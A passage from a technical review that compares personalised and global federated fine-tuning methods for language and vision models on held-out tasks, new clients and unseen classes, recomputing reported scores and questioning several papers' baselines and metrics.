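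| FedLoRA | −1.4 | −9.7 | −5.5 |
| PERADA | −5.9 | −13.3 | −16.0 |
| pFedMe | −6.2 | −13.4 | −16.0 |
| FedSDR | −11.1 | −22.7 | not tested |
| FedOA | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In both tests, FedOA goes from leading the global model to trailing it slightly. On Office-Home it trails on all four domains, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The other methods fall much further behind with 30 clients than with six. FedLoRA's gap grows from 1.4 to 9.7 points, and the small gains that it and pFedMe had on paraphrase become losses of about 7 to 8 points. If the 30 clients divide the same 6,000 examples, each has only 200, which would make a private adapter more likely to overfit.

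The results are therefore fairly good evidence that FedOA's personalised models are about as good as the global model on new tasks, but not that they are better. That would still be useful to an existing member, who would keep a local gain of about two points with little or no loss in performance on new tasks.

Even the evidence for a tie is flawed, because the unseen task influenced the method. *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* compares three distance functions on left-out reading comprehension and chooses the best one. Euclidean distance scored 67.6, Pearson 54.0 and cosine 51.2. Over the other three task families, FedOA's average lead is 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 over all four.

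The difference in scores between the two distances may also come more from the strength of the penalty than from its type. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, however long the feature vectors are, while Euclidean distance can be much larger for long vectors. With the same $\lambda$ of 0.5, the cosine penalty is probably too weak to hold the private adapter near the global one. The cosine version scores close to pFedMe's 50.8, and FedOA's score with Euclidean distance also drops when $\lambda$ is smaller. A fair comparison would tune $\lambda$ separately for each distance, on data from the participating tasks.

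### Comparing the scores with chance

The scores on entailment and paraphrase look low, especially compared with what a model could get by guessing. The appendix of *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* lists the datasets but not their answer options. SNLI and ANLI have three possible answers (entailment, contradiction and neutral). STS-B answers are similarity ratings from 0 to 5, which gives six options in whole numbers. In *FusionBench* (2024), a benchmark for methods that merge trained models, the MRPC prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

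Random guessing would therefore score 33.3% on entailment. On paraphrase it would score 50% on MRPC and 16.7% on STS-B, which also averages 33.3%. The pattern of eighths suggests that ROUGE-1 is equivalent to accuracy on these families, so the comparison with chance should be fair.

On entailment, the global model scores 43.0, almost ten points above chance, while PERADA, pFedMe and FedSDR score only three or four points above chance. The standard error for one model guessing on 400 questions is about 2.4 points, so these methods have lost most of whatever ability the global model has on the task. They score about six points below the global model, and the gap could not have been much larger, because guessing would score only about ten points below it.

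The paraphrase scores are harder to interpret, because a model can beat random guessing there without understanding the sentences. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that answered "yes" to every pair and guessed on STS-B would score about 42%. The seven methods score between 43.4 and 45.9, so none of them may have learned much about paraphrase from the other tasks. If so, differences of a point or two between them are weak evidence about generalisation, and paraphrase is the family where personalised models look best. Separate scores for MRPC and STS-B would help to settle this.

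For entailment and paraphrase, including the task family in training affects scores far more than the choice of method. FedIT scores 64.8 on entailment and 59.8 on paraphrase when they are among the training tasks, 22 and 16 points higher than when they are left out. Sentiment rises only from 80.6 to 82.8, probably because the pretrained model already does well on it.

The comparison has no zero-shot baseline, so a gap between the global and personalised models on a held-out task has two possible explanations. The global model may have learned something general that personalised training then destroyed, or it may have lost less of what LLaMA could already do than the personalised models did. On reading comprehension, for example, pFedMe's 50.8 could be far below LLaMA's score before fine-tuning or close to it.

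It is also unclear how capable that starting model was. *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* describes it as Alpaca-LoRA initialised with LLaMA-7B. Alpaca-LoRA is a project that fine-tunes LLaMA to follow general instructions. If the experiment began from those fine-tuned weights, the zero-shot scores could be fairly high. If it used only the project's code and began from the original LLaMA weights, they would probably be much lower, because the original LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions.

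The missing baseline also weakens the claim about centralised training. FedIT beats the centralised model on all four families, by 1.8 points on average, and *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* cites this as support for its theorem that the averaged model inherently generalises. But the centralised model trains for 10 epochs, while FedIT's clients make 40 passes over their data, with averaging after every second pass, so the difference might come from the training schedule. And if both models were worse than the starting model on unseen tasks, FedIT's advantage would only mean that it had forgotten less.

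### What other language studies hold out

Several other studies use similar data and vocabulary without leaving a task out of the federation. The most common setup comes from FedDPA, which takes eight language tasks from Flan and gives one to each client. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) uses it to test Fed-ALoRA, a method that halves communication compared with FedIT by sharing only part of each LoRA. The experiments use LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B and score with ROUGE-1, as FedOA's do. But each of the eight tasks has a client, so the averages measure how well a method serves participating clients, not how well it handles a new task.

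FedDPA examines what happens when a client's inputs change after training. Like Talasso and colleagues, it tests this with tasks that other clients hold. Neither paper runs a leave-one-task-out test, because the global model has received updates from a client with the tested task.

A more recent method, Het-CPFLoRA, comes closer to the problem that FedOA addresses. *Heterogeneous Customizable Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning Approach for Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that methods with two adapters per client, such as FedOA, have conflicting objectives. Het-CPFLoRA instead trains a single LoRA and splits it into a general and a personal part. The server combines the clients' general parts and compresses the result with a singular value decomposition, keeping only the most important directions in the matrix. Clients can also personalise to different degrees, whereas all FedOA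 clients use the same $\lambda$.

The step in Het-CPFLoRA that matters most for new tasks comes after training, when the method changes the weights of the general and personal parts for inputs that look unlike the client's own data. In principle this could avoid the losses in FedOA's table, because a client with film reviews could rely mostly on the general part when it gets a question about a news article. The model would then do roughly as well as the general part alone, provided it could recognise which inputs are unfamiliar.

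The abstract reports better personalisation and generalisation than earlier methods on two public benchmarks, but it does not define generalisation. The unfamiliar inputs could come from tasks that other clients hold, as in FedDPA, or from tasks that no client holds, so the result is not yet evidence about held-out tasks. A useful test would leave out a whole Flan family, as FedOA's experiment does, and score Het-CPFLoRA with reweighting, without it, and with the general part alone.

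## Tests on tasks held by other clients

A leave-one-task-out test requires a new training run for every task family left out. A much more common test requires only one federated training run, usually with one task per client, and scores each client's model on its own task and on the other clients' tasks.

With $K$ clients, the scores fill a square matrix with one row per client's model and one column per task. Let $O$ be the average of the diagonal, where each model faces its own task, and $R$ the average of the remaining entries. The all-task average, which most papers report, is

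$$T = \frac{O + (K-1)R}{K}$$

With eight clients, each client's own task makes up one eighth of $T$. A global model has the same row for every client, so its $O$, $R$ and $T$ are equal if the tasks have equal weight. When a paper reports a global model's average over the clients' own tasks, that figure is therefore also its all-task average.

The global model has an advantage on $T$, as in any test on other clients' data, because FedAvg minimises the average loss over all the clients' tasks, which is nearly what $T$ measures. If a personalised model does worse than the global model on $T$, that is therefore only weak evidence about how the two compare on data that is new to the whole federation.

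### FedDPA and the missing row

Yang, Long and colleagues introduced this setting for foundation models in 2024 in *Dual-Personalizing Adapter for Federated Foundation Models*, along with the method FedDPA. Their example is a client who normally writes emails in English and then needs translation for a project in Chinese. They assume that any new task is roughly a mixture of tasks that other clients have trained on, so the federation already holds the relevant knowledge.

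Each of the eight clients held one Flan task, cut to 300 training and 200 test examples. The tasks included paraphrase detection, entailment, punctuation repair and question classification. A second federation used eight other datasets, with tasks including summarisation and sentiment analysis. The model was LLaMA-7B with rank-8 LoRA, trained for 20 rounds of 10 local epochs each.

Each client has a global LoRA, which the server averages as in FedIT, and a local one that stays private. In the version called FedDPA-F, the client copies the finished global adapter and fine-tunes the copy. In FedDPA-T, it trains the local adapter in every round alongside a frozen global one. At test time, a layer with input $h$ produces

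$$W_0h + (1-\alpha)\,B_gA_gh + \alpha\,B_lA_lh$$

where $g$ marks the global LoRA and $l$ the local one. FedDPA-T uses a fixed $\alpha$ in training, but both versions compute it afresh for each test input. The client picks five of its own training examples, runs them and the new input through the model with the global adapter, and takes the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. It then multiplies this average by a constant $\lambda$, which is 1 for FedDPA-F and 0.5 or 0.3 for FedDPA-T. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an input with an average similarity of 0.8 gives the local adapter a weight of 0.4, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gives it 0.1.

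| Method | Own task, first federation | All tasks, first federation | Own task, second federation | All tasks, second federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 78.60 | 78.60 | 71.64 | 71.64 |
| FedIT (global) | 77.50 | 77.50 | 72.07 | 72.07 |
| Local-only | 76.64 | 42.86 | 68.64 | 40.88 |
| FedLoRA | 79.43 | 75.63 | 72.74 | 69.86 |
| FedDPA-F | 79.48 | 77.12 | 73.48 | 71.64 |
| FedDPA-T | 80.22 | 75.47 | 75.33 | 71.27 |

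Yang and colleagues omit the centralised and global models from the all-task half of their tables. The entries above for these models are derived from their own-task scores, since each is a single model. With these rows included, the global model beats every personalised method in both federations. Yang and colleagues do acknowledge that centralised or global models may have higher averages across all tasks.

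Because $T$ includes each client's own task, it slightly favours the personalised models. Solving the formula for $R$ gives their scores on the other seven tasks alone.

| Method | Gain over FedIT on own task | Gap to FedIT on the other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only | −0.9 and −3.4 | −39.5 and −35.2 |
| FedLoRA | +1.9 and +0.7 | −2.4 and −2.6 |
| FedDPA-F | +2.0 and +1.4 | −0.7 and −0.7 |
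| FedDPA-T | +2.7 and +3.3 | −2.7 and −1.4 |

FedDPA-F seems worthwhile for a client that mostly does its own task, since it gains one or two points there and loses 0.7 elsewhere. The loss is probably within the noise. One test example changes a task's accuracy by half a point, and the tables give no spread over repeated runs. The results for the second federation also contain a misprint. FedDPA-T's score on open-domain question answering is printed as 91.07, ten points above the next best method, but FedDPA-T's average is correct only if the score was 81.07.

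Local-only models do badly on other clients' tasks. The client with the punctuation task scores 97.4 on it and about 12 on the other seven. After 50 epochs of learning to copy sentences with corrected punctuation, a model may well do the same to a question instead of answering it. Federation prevents this, but a client needs a way to use the shared knowledge on unfamiliar inputs.

Mixing by input helps FedDPA-T mainly on tasks held by other clients. Without it, the all-task average falls from 75.47 to 60.06 in the first federation and from 71.27 to 63.57 in the second, while own-task scores drop by less than two points. FedDPA-F barely changes (77.12 against 76.97 in the first federation), most likely because its local adapter starts as a copy of the global one and stays close to it.

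FedDPA-T's scores also depend on the similarity measure. When Yang and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with one based on Euclidean distance, FedDPA-T scored 77.58 on own tasks and 77.30 on all tasks. Both scores nearly match the global model's, so the new measure presumably gave the local adapter very little weight. Cosine similarity gives the adapter more weight, and FedDPA-T then scores higher on its own task and lower on the others. Raising the mixing weight also lowers the all-task average but does not reliably raise the own-task score.

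An appendix includes a test on three tasks that no client trained on. FedDPA-T beats the global model on these by 0.1 to 2.4 points, whereas the global model does better on other clients' tasks. Three tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the reversal is a good reason not to substitute one test for the other.

FedDPA is still a common baseline in 2026, though often only for clients' own tasks. *FedTreeLoRA* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with LLaMA-2-7B on four Flan tasks, with two clients per task. FedDPA averaged 60.55 and FedIT 57.62, a gain of 2.9 points on clients' own tasks, close to the 2.7 that FedDPA-T gained in its original test.

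### Choosing an adapter for each input

FedRouter, a method by Talasso and colleagues, trains an adapter for each task instead of each client. Each client uses the pretrained model to turn its training examples into vectors, then groups them with k-means clustering. It trains one adapter per group and sends each adapter to the server with its group's centre. The server clusters the centres from all clients and averages the adapters whose centres fall in the same cluster, so two clients that both summarise dialogues share an adapter without declaring their task.

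At test time, FedRouter assigns each input to the nearest centre and uses that centre's adapter. In local mode, the client can choose only among its own groups, while in global mode it can choose any adapter in the federation. Local mode is safer when the client's tasks have not changed, because there are fewer wrong adapters to choose from. Global mode is for new tasks.

Talasso and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on paraphrase detection, turning structured data into text, dialogue summarisation and headline-style summarisation. Each of the eight clients had 600 training examples from one task, and two clients had each task. The scores are ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

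| Method | Own task | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT (global) | 0.546 | 0.570 |
| Local-only | 0.553 | 0.255 |
| FedCluster | 0.561 | 0.252 |
| FedSA-LoRA | 0.554 | 0.247 |
| FedDPA | 0.556 | 0.461 |
| FedRouter | 0.561 | 0.583 |

The abstract reports a relative improvement in generalisation of up to about 136%. This figure compares FedRouter's score of 0.583 with FedSA-LoRA's 0.247, the lowest in the table, a gap of 33.6 points. FedRouter's lead over the global model is small, at 1.3 points or about 2%. If the all-task scores come from five runs, as the own-task scores do, this lead is about twice its standard error, so it may be real.

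FedIT is a single model and each task has the same number of clients, so its scores in the two columns should agree, but they differ by 2.4 points. FedRouter's differ by 2.2 points. The all-task test probably used different examples or runs, so subtracting one column from the other would be misleading.

A comparison with FedCluster shows that the 33 points come from FedRouter letting clients use one another's adapters, which FedCluster does not. FedCluster groups similar clients and averages the adapters within each group, which in this experiment should produce one adapter per task, as FedRouter does. The two tie at 0.561 on clients' own tasks, but FedRouter does far better on all tasks. A federation whose members want to keep their adapters private could not have this advantage.

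FedRouter also has an easy routing problem, because the pretrained model represents the four tasks very differently. Talasso and colleagues report a clustering accuracy of 100% when each client holds one task and 95.4% when every client holds all four. A task that no client trained on has no matching adapter, and FedRouter has no adapter averaged over all tasks to fall back on. It would pick the nearest specialist, and specialists do very badly outside their own task. Without a test on held-out tasks, there is little reason to expect FedRouter to keep its small lead over the global model on them.

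Other methods learn the routing instead of computing it from distances. In *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, 2025), the server groups clients by similarity and trains an adapter for each group, and clients choose among these. In the method of Xiang and colleagues, each client's router weighs the client's own adapter against those of its cluster and of other clusters for every token. The client trains this router only on its own data, not on other clients' tasks, and the method always uses the client's own adapter. Both choices suit the client's usual tasks but could make it harder to route unfamiliar inputs to other clients' adapters.

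### What goes wrong when clients average B and A

FedIT is the global model in all these comparisons, but a federation could build a better one. In FedIT, the server averages the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately, although each client's learned update is the product $BA$.

Suppose each matrix is a single number. Client 1 learns $B_1 = 3$ and $A_1 = 1$, and client 2 learns $B_2 = 1$ and $A_2 = 3$. Both products are 3, so both clients learn the same update. The server averages each factor to 2, and the global update becomes $2 \times 2 = 4$ instead of 3.

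For any two clients with equal weight, the error is

$$\frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2}{2} - \frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)}{4}$$

In the example, the error is $(2 \times -2)/4 = -1$, the difference between 3 and 4. *FedPA-LoRA* (Jeon, Her and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to cross-client terms such as $B_1A_2$, which combine half of one client's adapter with half of another's. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) makes the same point for any number of clients and treats the error as structural, not numerical.

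The error disappears if the clients agree on either factor, so some methods freeze $A$ and train only $B$, which makes the adapter less flexible. For the same reason, the error should be worst when clients have different tasks. Xiang and colleagues trained 12 clients on four tasks and found that the entries of $B$ were clearly more alike among clients with the same task than among clients with different tasks. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error also compounds from round to round.

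Better averaging cannot remove all of it. Suppose client 1's adapter maps the first input feature to the first output feature, and client 2's maps the second to the second, each with strength 1 and rank 1. The average of the two products is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{but separate averaging gives}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each client has half the effect it should have had, and each feature now also affects the wrong output. Yet no rank-1 adapter could come closer to the true average in squared error, because that average has rank 2. In the single-number example, the server could have fixed the problem by choosing better weights, but here it would need a larger adapter.

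More exact averaging can disrupt the next round of training. Jeon and colleagues compared methods on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, with three clients sharing MNLI, an entailment dataset. FlexLoRA, which averages the products and then finds the closest low-rank adapter, had a much smaller averaging error than FedIT. But the factors it sent back differed most from those the clients had been training, which causes the disruption. Jeon and colleagues therefore have clients keep their own factors and penalise the distance between their product and the global one.

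### Paired local and global scores

Poor averaging lowers the global model's score on every task, which can make personalisation look more valuable than it is. It also makes the shared part of a personalised method look worse on general data. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much this matters. Its method, FLoRA-NA, gives each client two weights, one for its $B$ and one for its $A$. The server chooses the weights so that the product of the weighted sums is as close as possible to the average of the clients' products.

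RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on seven language tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, one task at a time. Each dataset was split among ten clients, with label proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. All clients therefore have the same task and differ mostly in their label proportions.

Each method has a local score, from evaluating each client's model on that client's own test data, and a global score, from evaluating the aggregated model on a common test set.

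| Method | Clients' models, own test data | Aggregated model, common test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | 85.24 | 71.23 | 14.0 |
| FedDPA | 87.40 | 70.02 | 17.4 |
| FedSA-LoRA | 87.69 | 62.12 | 25.6 |
| FedEx-LoRA | 84.89 | 78.58 | 6.3 |
| FLoRA-NA | 86.25 | 81.81 | 4.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues call the difference a generalisation gap, but both the model and the test data change between the two columns. A client whose film reviews are 90% positive can score 90% on its own data by always answering "positive", but would score 50% on a balanced test set that way. Measuring a held-out gap would require the scores of the clients' models on the common test set, which the table does not include.

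FedSA-LoRA's server never receives $B$, so Nguyen and colleagues approximated the global score by combining each client's own $B$ with the averaged $A$. The score, 62.12, is nine points below FedIT's and is the closest result in the table to a test of a personalised model on general data. It may understate what the clients' models could do, because each $B$ was trained with an $A$ other than the averaged one.

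FedEx-LoRA corrects FedIT's averaging exactly, by sending clients the leftover error as a large extra matrix. Its aggregated model scores 7.4 points above FedIT's, and its local score is only 0.4 points lower. FLoRA-NA, which also averages better than FedIT, improves the aggregated model by 10.6 points and the local score by 1.0. If the conflict between shared and personal performance were entirely due to the clients' data, a better shared model should have noticeably lowered local scores. Exact averaging alone removes about half of FedIT's 14-point gap between local and aggregated scores, so poor averaging probably accounts for a good part of the apparent trade-off in this experiment.

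FLoRA-NA only approximates the average, yet it beats FedEx-LoRA, which computes it exactly, by 3.2 points. Some of its gain must therefore come from something other than accurate averaging. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FedEx-LoRA adds its correction to the frozen weights, where later training cannot adjust it.

Their FedIT baseline also seems unusually weak. With 100 clients it scores 24.5% on QNLI and 26.6% on SST-2, though each task has only two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%. With 20 clients it scores 56.1% on QNLI, while Bian and colleagues report 87.0% for FedIT in *FedTreeLoRA* with the same model, number of clients and Dirichlet parameter. Bian and colleagues average over the clients' own test data, and the two training schedules differ, but these differences can hardly explain a 31-point gap if both papers scored the shared model.

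Yang and colleagues' centralised baseline is trained on pooled data without averaging, so comparing it with FedIT gives a rough idea of how much averaging lowers scores in their federations. The baseline beats FedIT by 1.1 points in the first federation and trails it by 0.4 in the second. The training schedules differ here as well, but averaging error can hardly have lowered FedIT's scores by ten points. FedDPA-T also beats the baseline on clients' own tasks, by 1.6 and 3.7 points, so most of its local gain over FedIT seems to come from personalisation rather than from correcting averaging error.

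## Tests on new clients and new classes

Tests on other clients' tasks favour the global model. Researchers can reduce that advantage by testing on data from clients left out of training, or by testing whether each client's model recognises classes left out of training.

Tests on new clients or new classes don't require a new domain. In one DomainNet test below, the new client has sketches, but nine participants had sketches too. In the tests on new classes, those classes come from the same datasets as the training classes, so their style is familiar. Tests on new classes also need a model like CLIP, because an ordinary image classifier has outputs only for its training classes.

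### New clients that do not train

Yashwanth, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers*, train on 90% of clients and test on the remaining 10% without further tuning. They use 100 clients for CIFAR-100 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, with ten classes per client. For iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, they train on 916 clients and hold out 102. For DomainNet, limited to its ten most frequent classes, they train on 54 clients and hold out six, one from each domain, so the test includes no new domains.

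Their method, PEP-FedPT, has no private trainable parameters. All clients share one general prompt and one prompt per class, and the model mixes the class prompts afresh for every image. The weight of class $c$ is

$$s_c = \frac{\delta_c \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z,\mu_c)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \delta_j \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z,\mu_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

where $z$ is the image's classification token at a middle layer, $\mu_c$ is the average token for class $c$ across clients, and $\delta_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's own data. The constant $\tau$ is 0.05. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to maples and 0.78 to oaks. A client with equal numbers of both gives the maple prompt a weight of 60% and the oak prompt 40%, ignoring other classes. A client with no oaks gives the maple prompt all the weight.

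A new client receives only global parameters, but it must supply its own label frequencies. The table gives accuracy first on participants' test data, then on new clients' data.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedVPT (global prompt) | 83.6 / 82.4 | 51.7 / 48.1 | 82.9 / 83.7 |
| FedVPT-D (global prompts in every layer) | 85.1 / 84.9 | 57.1 / 53.2 | 87.1 / 87.5 |
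| SGPT (shared and group prompts) | 83.9 / 83.6 | 55.8 / 53.8 | 86.6 / 87.3 |
| P-PT (personalised prompts) | 76.0 / 72.2 | 43.9 / 41.2 | 82.9 / 83.1 |
| pFedPG (personalised prompts) | 93.3 / none | 55.6 / none | 88.3 / none |
| PEP-FedPT | 95.7 / 93.7 | 62.4 / 54.2 | 90.3 / 88.7 |

PEP-FedPT leads by about nine points on new CIFAR-100 clients, and on Tiny-ImageNet it scores 90.6 against 78.1 for the next best method. Nearly all of this lead probably comes from using each client's label frequencies. With every client taking part, a shared prompt alone scores 83.6 on CIFAR-100. Adding class prompts without label frequencies raises the score to 84.0, and adding the frequencies raises it to 95.5. Each client has only ten of the 100 classes, so its label frequencies rule out the other 90. The global baselines did not have this information, and multiplying their predicted probabilities by the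 client's label frequencies might close much of the gap.

On iNaturalist, PEP-FedPT leads FedVPT-D by 5.3 points on participants but by 1.0 on new clients, where it leads SGPT by only 0.4. This may be because about 100,000 training images are spread over 1,203 species, so the prompts for many species may come from only a few clients. On CIFAR-100 and DomainNet, the global prompts do about as well on new clients as on participants. In both cases, the new clients' images come from the same pool or the same domains as the participants' images, as in the digit experiment of Yuan and colleagues.

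The comparison gives little evidence about private prompts. In pFedPG, the server generates a prompt for each client, which the client then tunes. Yashwanth and colleagues write that pFedPG fails on new clients, but their table lists its scores there as not applicable, and they acknowledge that it was not designed for this test. P-PT trails FedVPT by 6.9 points on new iNaturalist clients. But it also trails by 7.8 points on participating clients, so it is weak on this dataset overall rather than trading generalisation for local accuracy.

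### New clients that tune first

*HiLoRA* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) holds out 20% of clients and lets each of them train for five epochs on its own data before testing. Every method gets this local training, so the scores measure how good a starting point the federation provides, not how well an existing member's personalised model would perform on the new client's data.

HiLoRA adds three LoRA adapters to a vision transformer. All clients first train a root adapter together. The server then groups clients whose $B$ matrices point in similar directions, and each group trains a cluster adapter. Finally, each client trains a private leaf adapter. Each level is frozen before the next begins, and a penalty discourages a new adapter from reusing the directions of earlier ones. A new client trains for a few steps to get its own $B$ matrix, finds the cluster with the closest directions, and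 receives the root adapter and that cluster's adapter. It then trains its own leaf adapter.

The CIFAR-100 tests have 100 clients and three kinds of label skew, in which each client gets a Dirichlet mix of classes, one or two superclasses (groups of related classes), or ten classes. The DomainNet tests have 90 clients across six domains, again with ten classes each. All scores below are for new clients after tuning.

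| Method | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet | CIFAR-100, superclasses | CIFAR-100, ten classes | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 52.1 | 63.9 | 75.6 | 66.5 |
| FedIT (global) | 75.3 | 68.7 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| FlexLoRA (global) | 80.8 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| FedSA-LoRA | 81.3 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 79.7 |
| FDLoRA | 75.4 | 70.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| FedDPA-F | 82.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| FedDPA-T | 81.0 | 73.8 | 87.9 | 83.5 |
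| PF2LoRA | 80.2 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 80.1 |
| FedALT | 75.6 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 74.3 |
| HiLoRA | 84.1 | 85.9 | 94.0 | 86.1 |

The table has six personalised methods besides HiLoRA. On the three CIFAR-100 splits, three, four and three of them respectively beat the better global model. None does on DomainNet, where clients also differ in style. These differences are uncertain. On DomainNet, every method has a spread of 11 to 21 points across clients, and there are only about 18 new clients, so a gap of two or three points could easily be noise.

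Although FedSA-LoRA gives a new client no trained $B$, it does much better than this design would suggest, beating FedIT on two of the CIFAR-100 splits after five epochs of tuning. This ranking would almost certainly be different without tuning.

HiLoRA's main advantage is its cluster adapter. With only the root and cluster adapters, new clients score 81.1 on the superclass split and 84.9 on DomainNet, above the other methods' best scores after five epochs. The private leaf adapter adds another 4.8 and 1.2 points. A new client from a known domain should find a suitable cluster, but a domain new to the federation has no cluster trained for it. Peng and colleagues did not hold out a domain, so their test can't show whether the closest cluster adapter would still beat a global adapter there.

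Some personalised methods also perform worse on new clients than their scores on participants suggest. On DomainNet, FedDPA-F drops from 86.0 on participants to 83.1 on new clients and FedALT from 79.6 to 74.3, while FlexLoRA stays level at 83.9 and 84.0. Part of the drop must come from shorter training, because participants train for up to 100 epochs and new clients for only five.

### New classes with BLEND

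Abdisarabshali and colleagues score each client's final model on the half of the classes held out of training, so their tests measure the personalised models. The ten datasets include pets, cars, flowers, aircraft, food, textures and satellite images. The ten clients share 16 training images per class.

The fairest global baseline for prompt methods is PromptFL. For adapter methods it is MMA+FedAvg, which averages adapters in both of CLIP's encoders. The scores below are averages over the ten datasets.

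| Method | Own classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.2 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| PromptFL (global) | 78.8 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| MMA+FedAvg (global) | 82.7 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| pFedMMA | 78.0 | 66.7 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| FedPGP | 87.9 | 64.4 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
| pFedMoAP | 92.0 | 66.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| PromptFolio | 85.8 | 50.8 | 61.9 | 68.3 |
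| FedPHA | 92.4 | 47.9 | 61.2 | 70.1 |
| FedOTP | 85.9 | 32.6 | 45.4 | 59.2 |
| BLEND | 92.9 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 83.8 |

All five personalised prompt methods beat PromptFL on their own classes but trail it on unseen ones by 3.5 to 37 points. BLEND is the only trained model that beats zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes, and its lead is 0.8 points. It gains 6.6 points on satellite images and 5.4 on textures but loses 4.7 on cars.

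BLEND beats MMA+FedAvg by 1.5 points on unseen classes, but the two also differ in their training loss, so the lead is not evidence that private parameters help. A better comparison is with a version of BLEND that averages every trainable part, including the normally private projection adapter. That version scores 75.4 on unseen classes, against 74.6 for BLEND. Keeping the adapter private therefore lowers the score on unseen classes by 0.8 points, a small drop compared with its large gain on clients' own classes. The drop is probably small because the private branch has a weight of only 9% in the final image vector.

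### How the harmonic mean changes the ranking

Let $P$ be accuracy on a client's own classes and $U$ accuracy on unseen ones. The harmonic mean is $H = 2PU/(P+U)$, and it falls below the arithmetic mean by

$$\frac{P+U}{2} - \frac{2PU}{P+U} = \frac{(P-U)^2}{2(P+U)}$$

For small changes, one point of accuracy on unseen classes affects the score as much as $(P/U)^2$ points on a client's own classes, where $P$ and $U$ are the accuracies on own and unseen classes. At pFedMoAP's average accuracies, this ratio is about 1.9.

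On the aircraft dataset, the ranking depends on which mean is used. pFedMoAP scores about 65.5 on clients' own classes and 18.6 on unseen ones, while MMA+FedAvg scores 38.9 and 33.8. pFedMoAP leads on the arithmetic mean, 42.0 to 36.3, but MMA+FedAvg leads on the harmonic mean, 36.1 to 29.0. Across all ten datasets, switching to the harmonic mean moves two global methods above personalised ones, MMA+FedAvg above pFedMoAP and PromptFL above FedPGP. Abdisarabshali and colleagues compute a harmonic mean for each dataset and then average them, which penalises imbalance more heavily than taking the harmonic mean of the overall scores.

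A method can have a high harmonic mean and still do poorly on unseen classes. pFedMoAP has a higher harmonic mean than zero-shot CLIP but scores 7.4 points lower on unseen classes. As the federation grows from 10 to 30 clients, BLEND's lead in harmonic mean over the best baseline rises from 4.8 to 6.1 points, but its lead over MMA+FedAvg on unseen classes shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6 points.

### New classes with pFedMMA

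Ghiasvand and colleagues use seven datasets and ten clients, each with its own set of classes. Their method, pFedMMA, inserts adapters in the last three layers of both CLIP encoders. Each adapter shrinks its input vector, passes it through a small matrix that the image and text encoders share, and expands it again. Clients average only these small matrices, which have 3,072 trainable parameters in total, and keep the other 249,000 or so private.

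They report three scores, for a client's own classes, for other clients' classes and for classes nobody trained on. Their harmonic mean combines all three:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/P + 1/O + 1/U}$$

where $O$ is accuracy on other clients' classes.

| Method | Own classes | Other clients' classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.4 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| PromptFL (global) | 88.9 | 89.0 | 75.4 | 83.1 |
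| FedCLIP-Adapter (global) | 79.0 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
| FedPGP | 95.4 | 76.5 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| pFedMoAP | 97.9 | 61.8 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| FedOTP | 97.3 | 18.0 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| pFedMMA | 97.2 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 84.2 |

Ghiasvand and colleagues' claim that pFedMMA has the highest accuracy on other clients' classes and on unseen ones is true only among the personalised methods. FedCLIP-Adapter, which averages its adapters, is 0.6 points better on unseen classes, and PromptFL is 11.6 points better on other clients' classes. pFedMMA is 0.3 points above zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes, so its private parameters seem to do little harm there, but there is no sign that they help.

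The choice of mean affects the ranking here too. FedPGP beats FedCLIP-Adapter on the arithmetic mean, 81.2 to 80.1, but trails it on the harmonic mean. pFedMMA leads on both means.

The two studies report different results for pFedMMA. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, zero-shot CLIP scores 75.2 on unseen classes in both. Ghiasvand and colleagues report 74.9 for pFedMMA and 64.5 for PromptFL, while Abdisarabshali and colleagues report 70.5 and 70.8. The studies use different class splits across clients and different training settings. Each study's own method also comes first in its results, so a lead of a few points over a rival's method in either table is weak evidence that the method is better.

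### Real sites and real users

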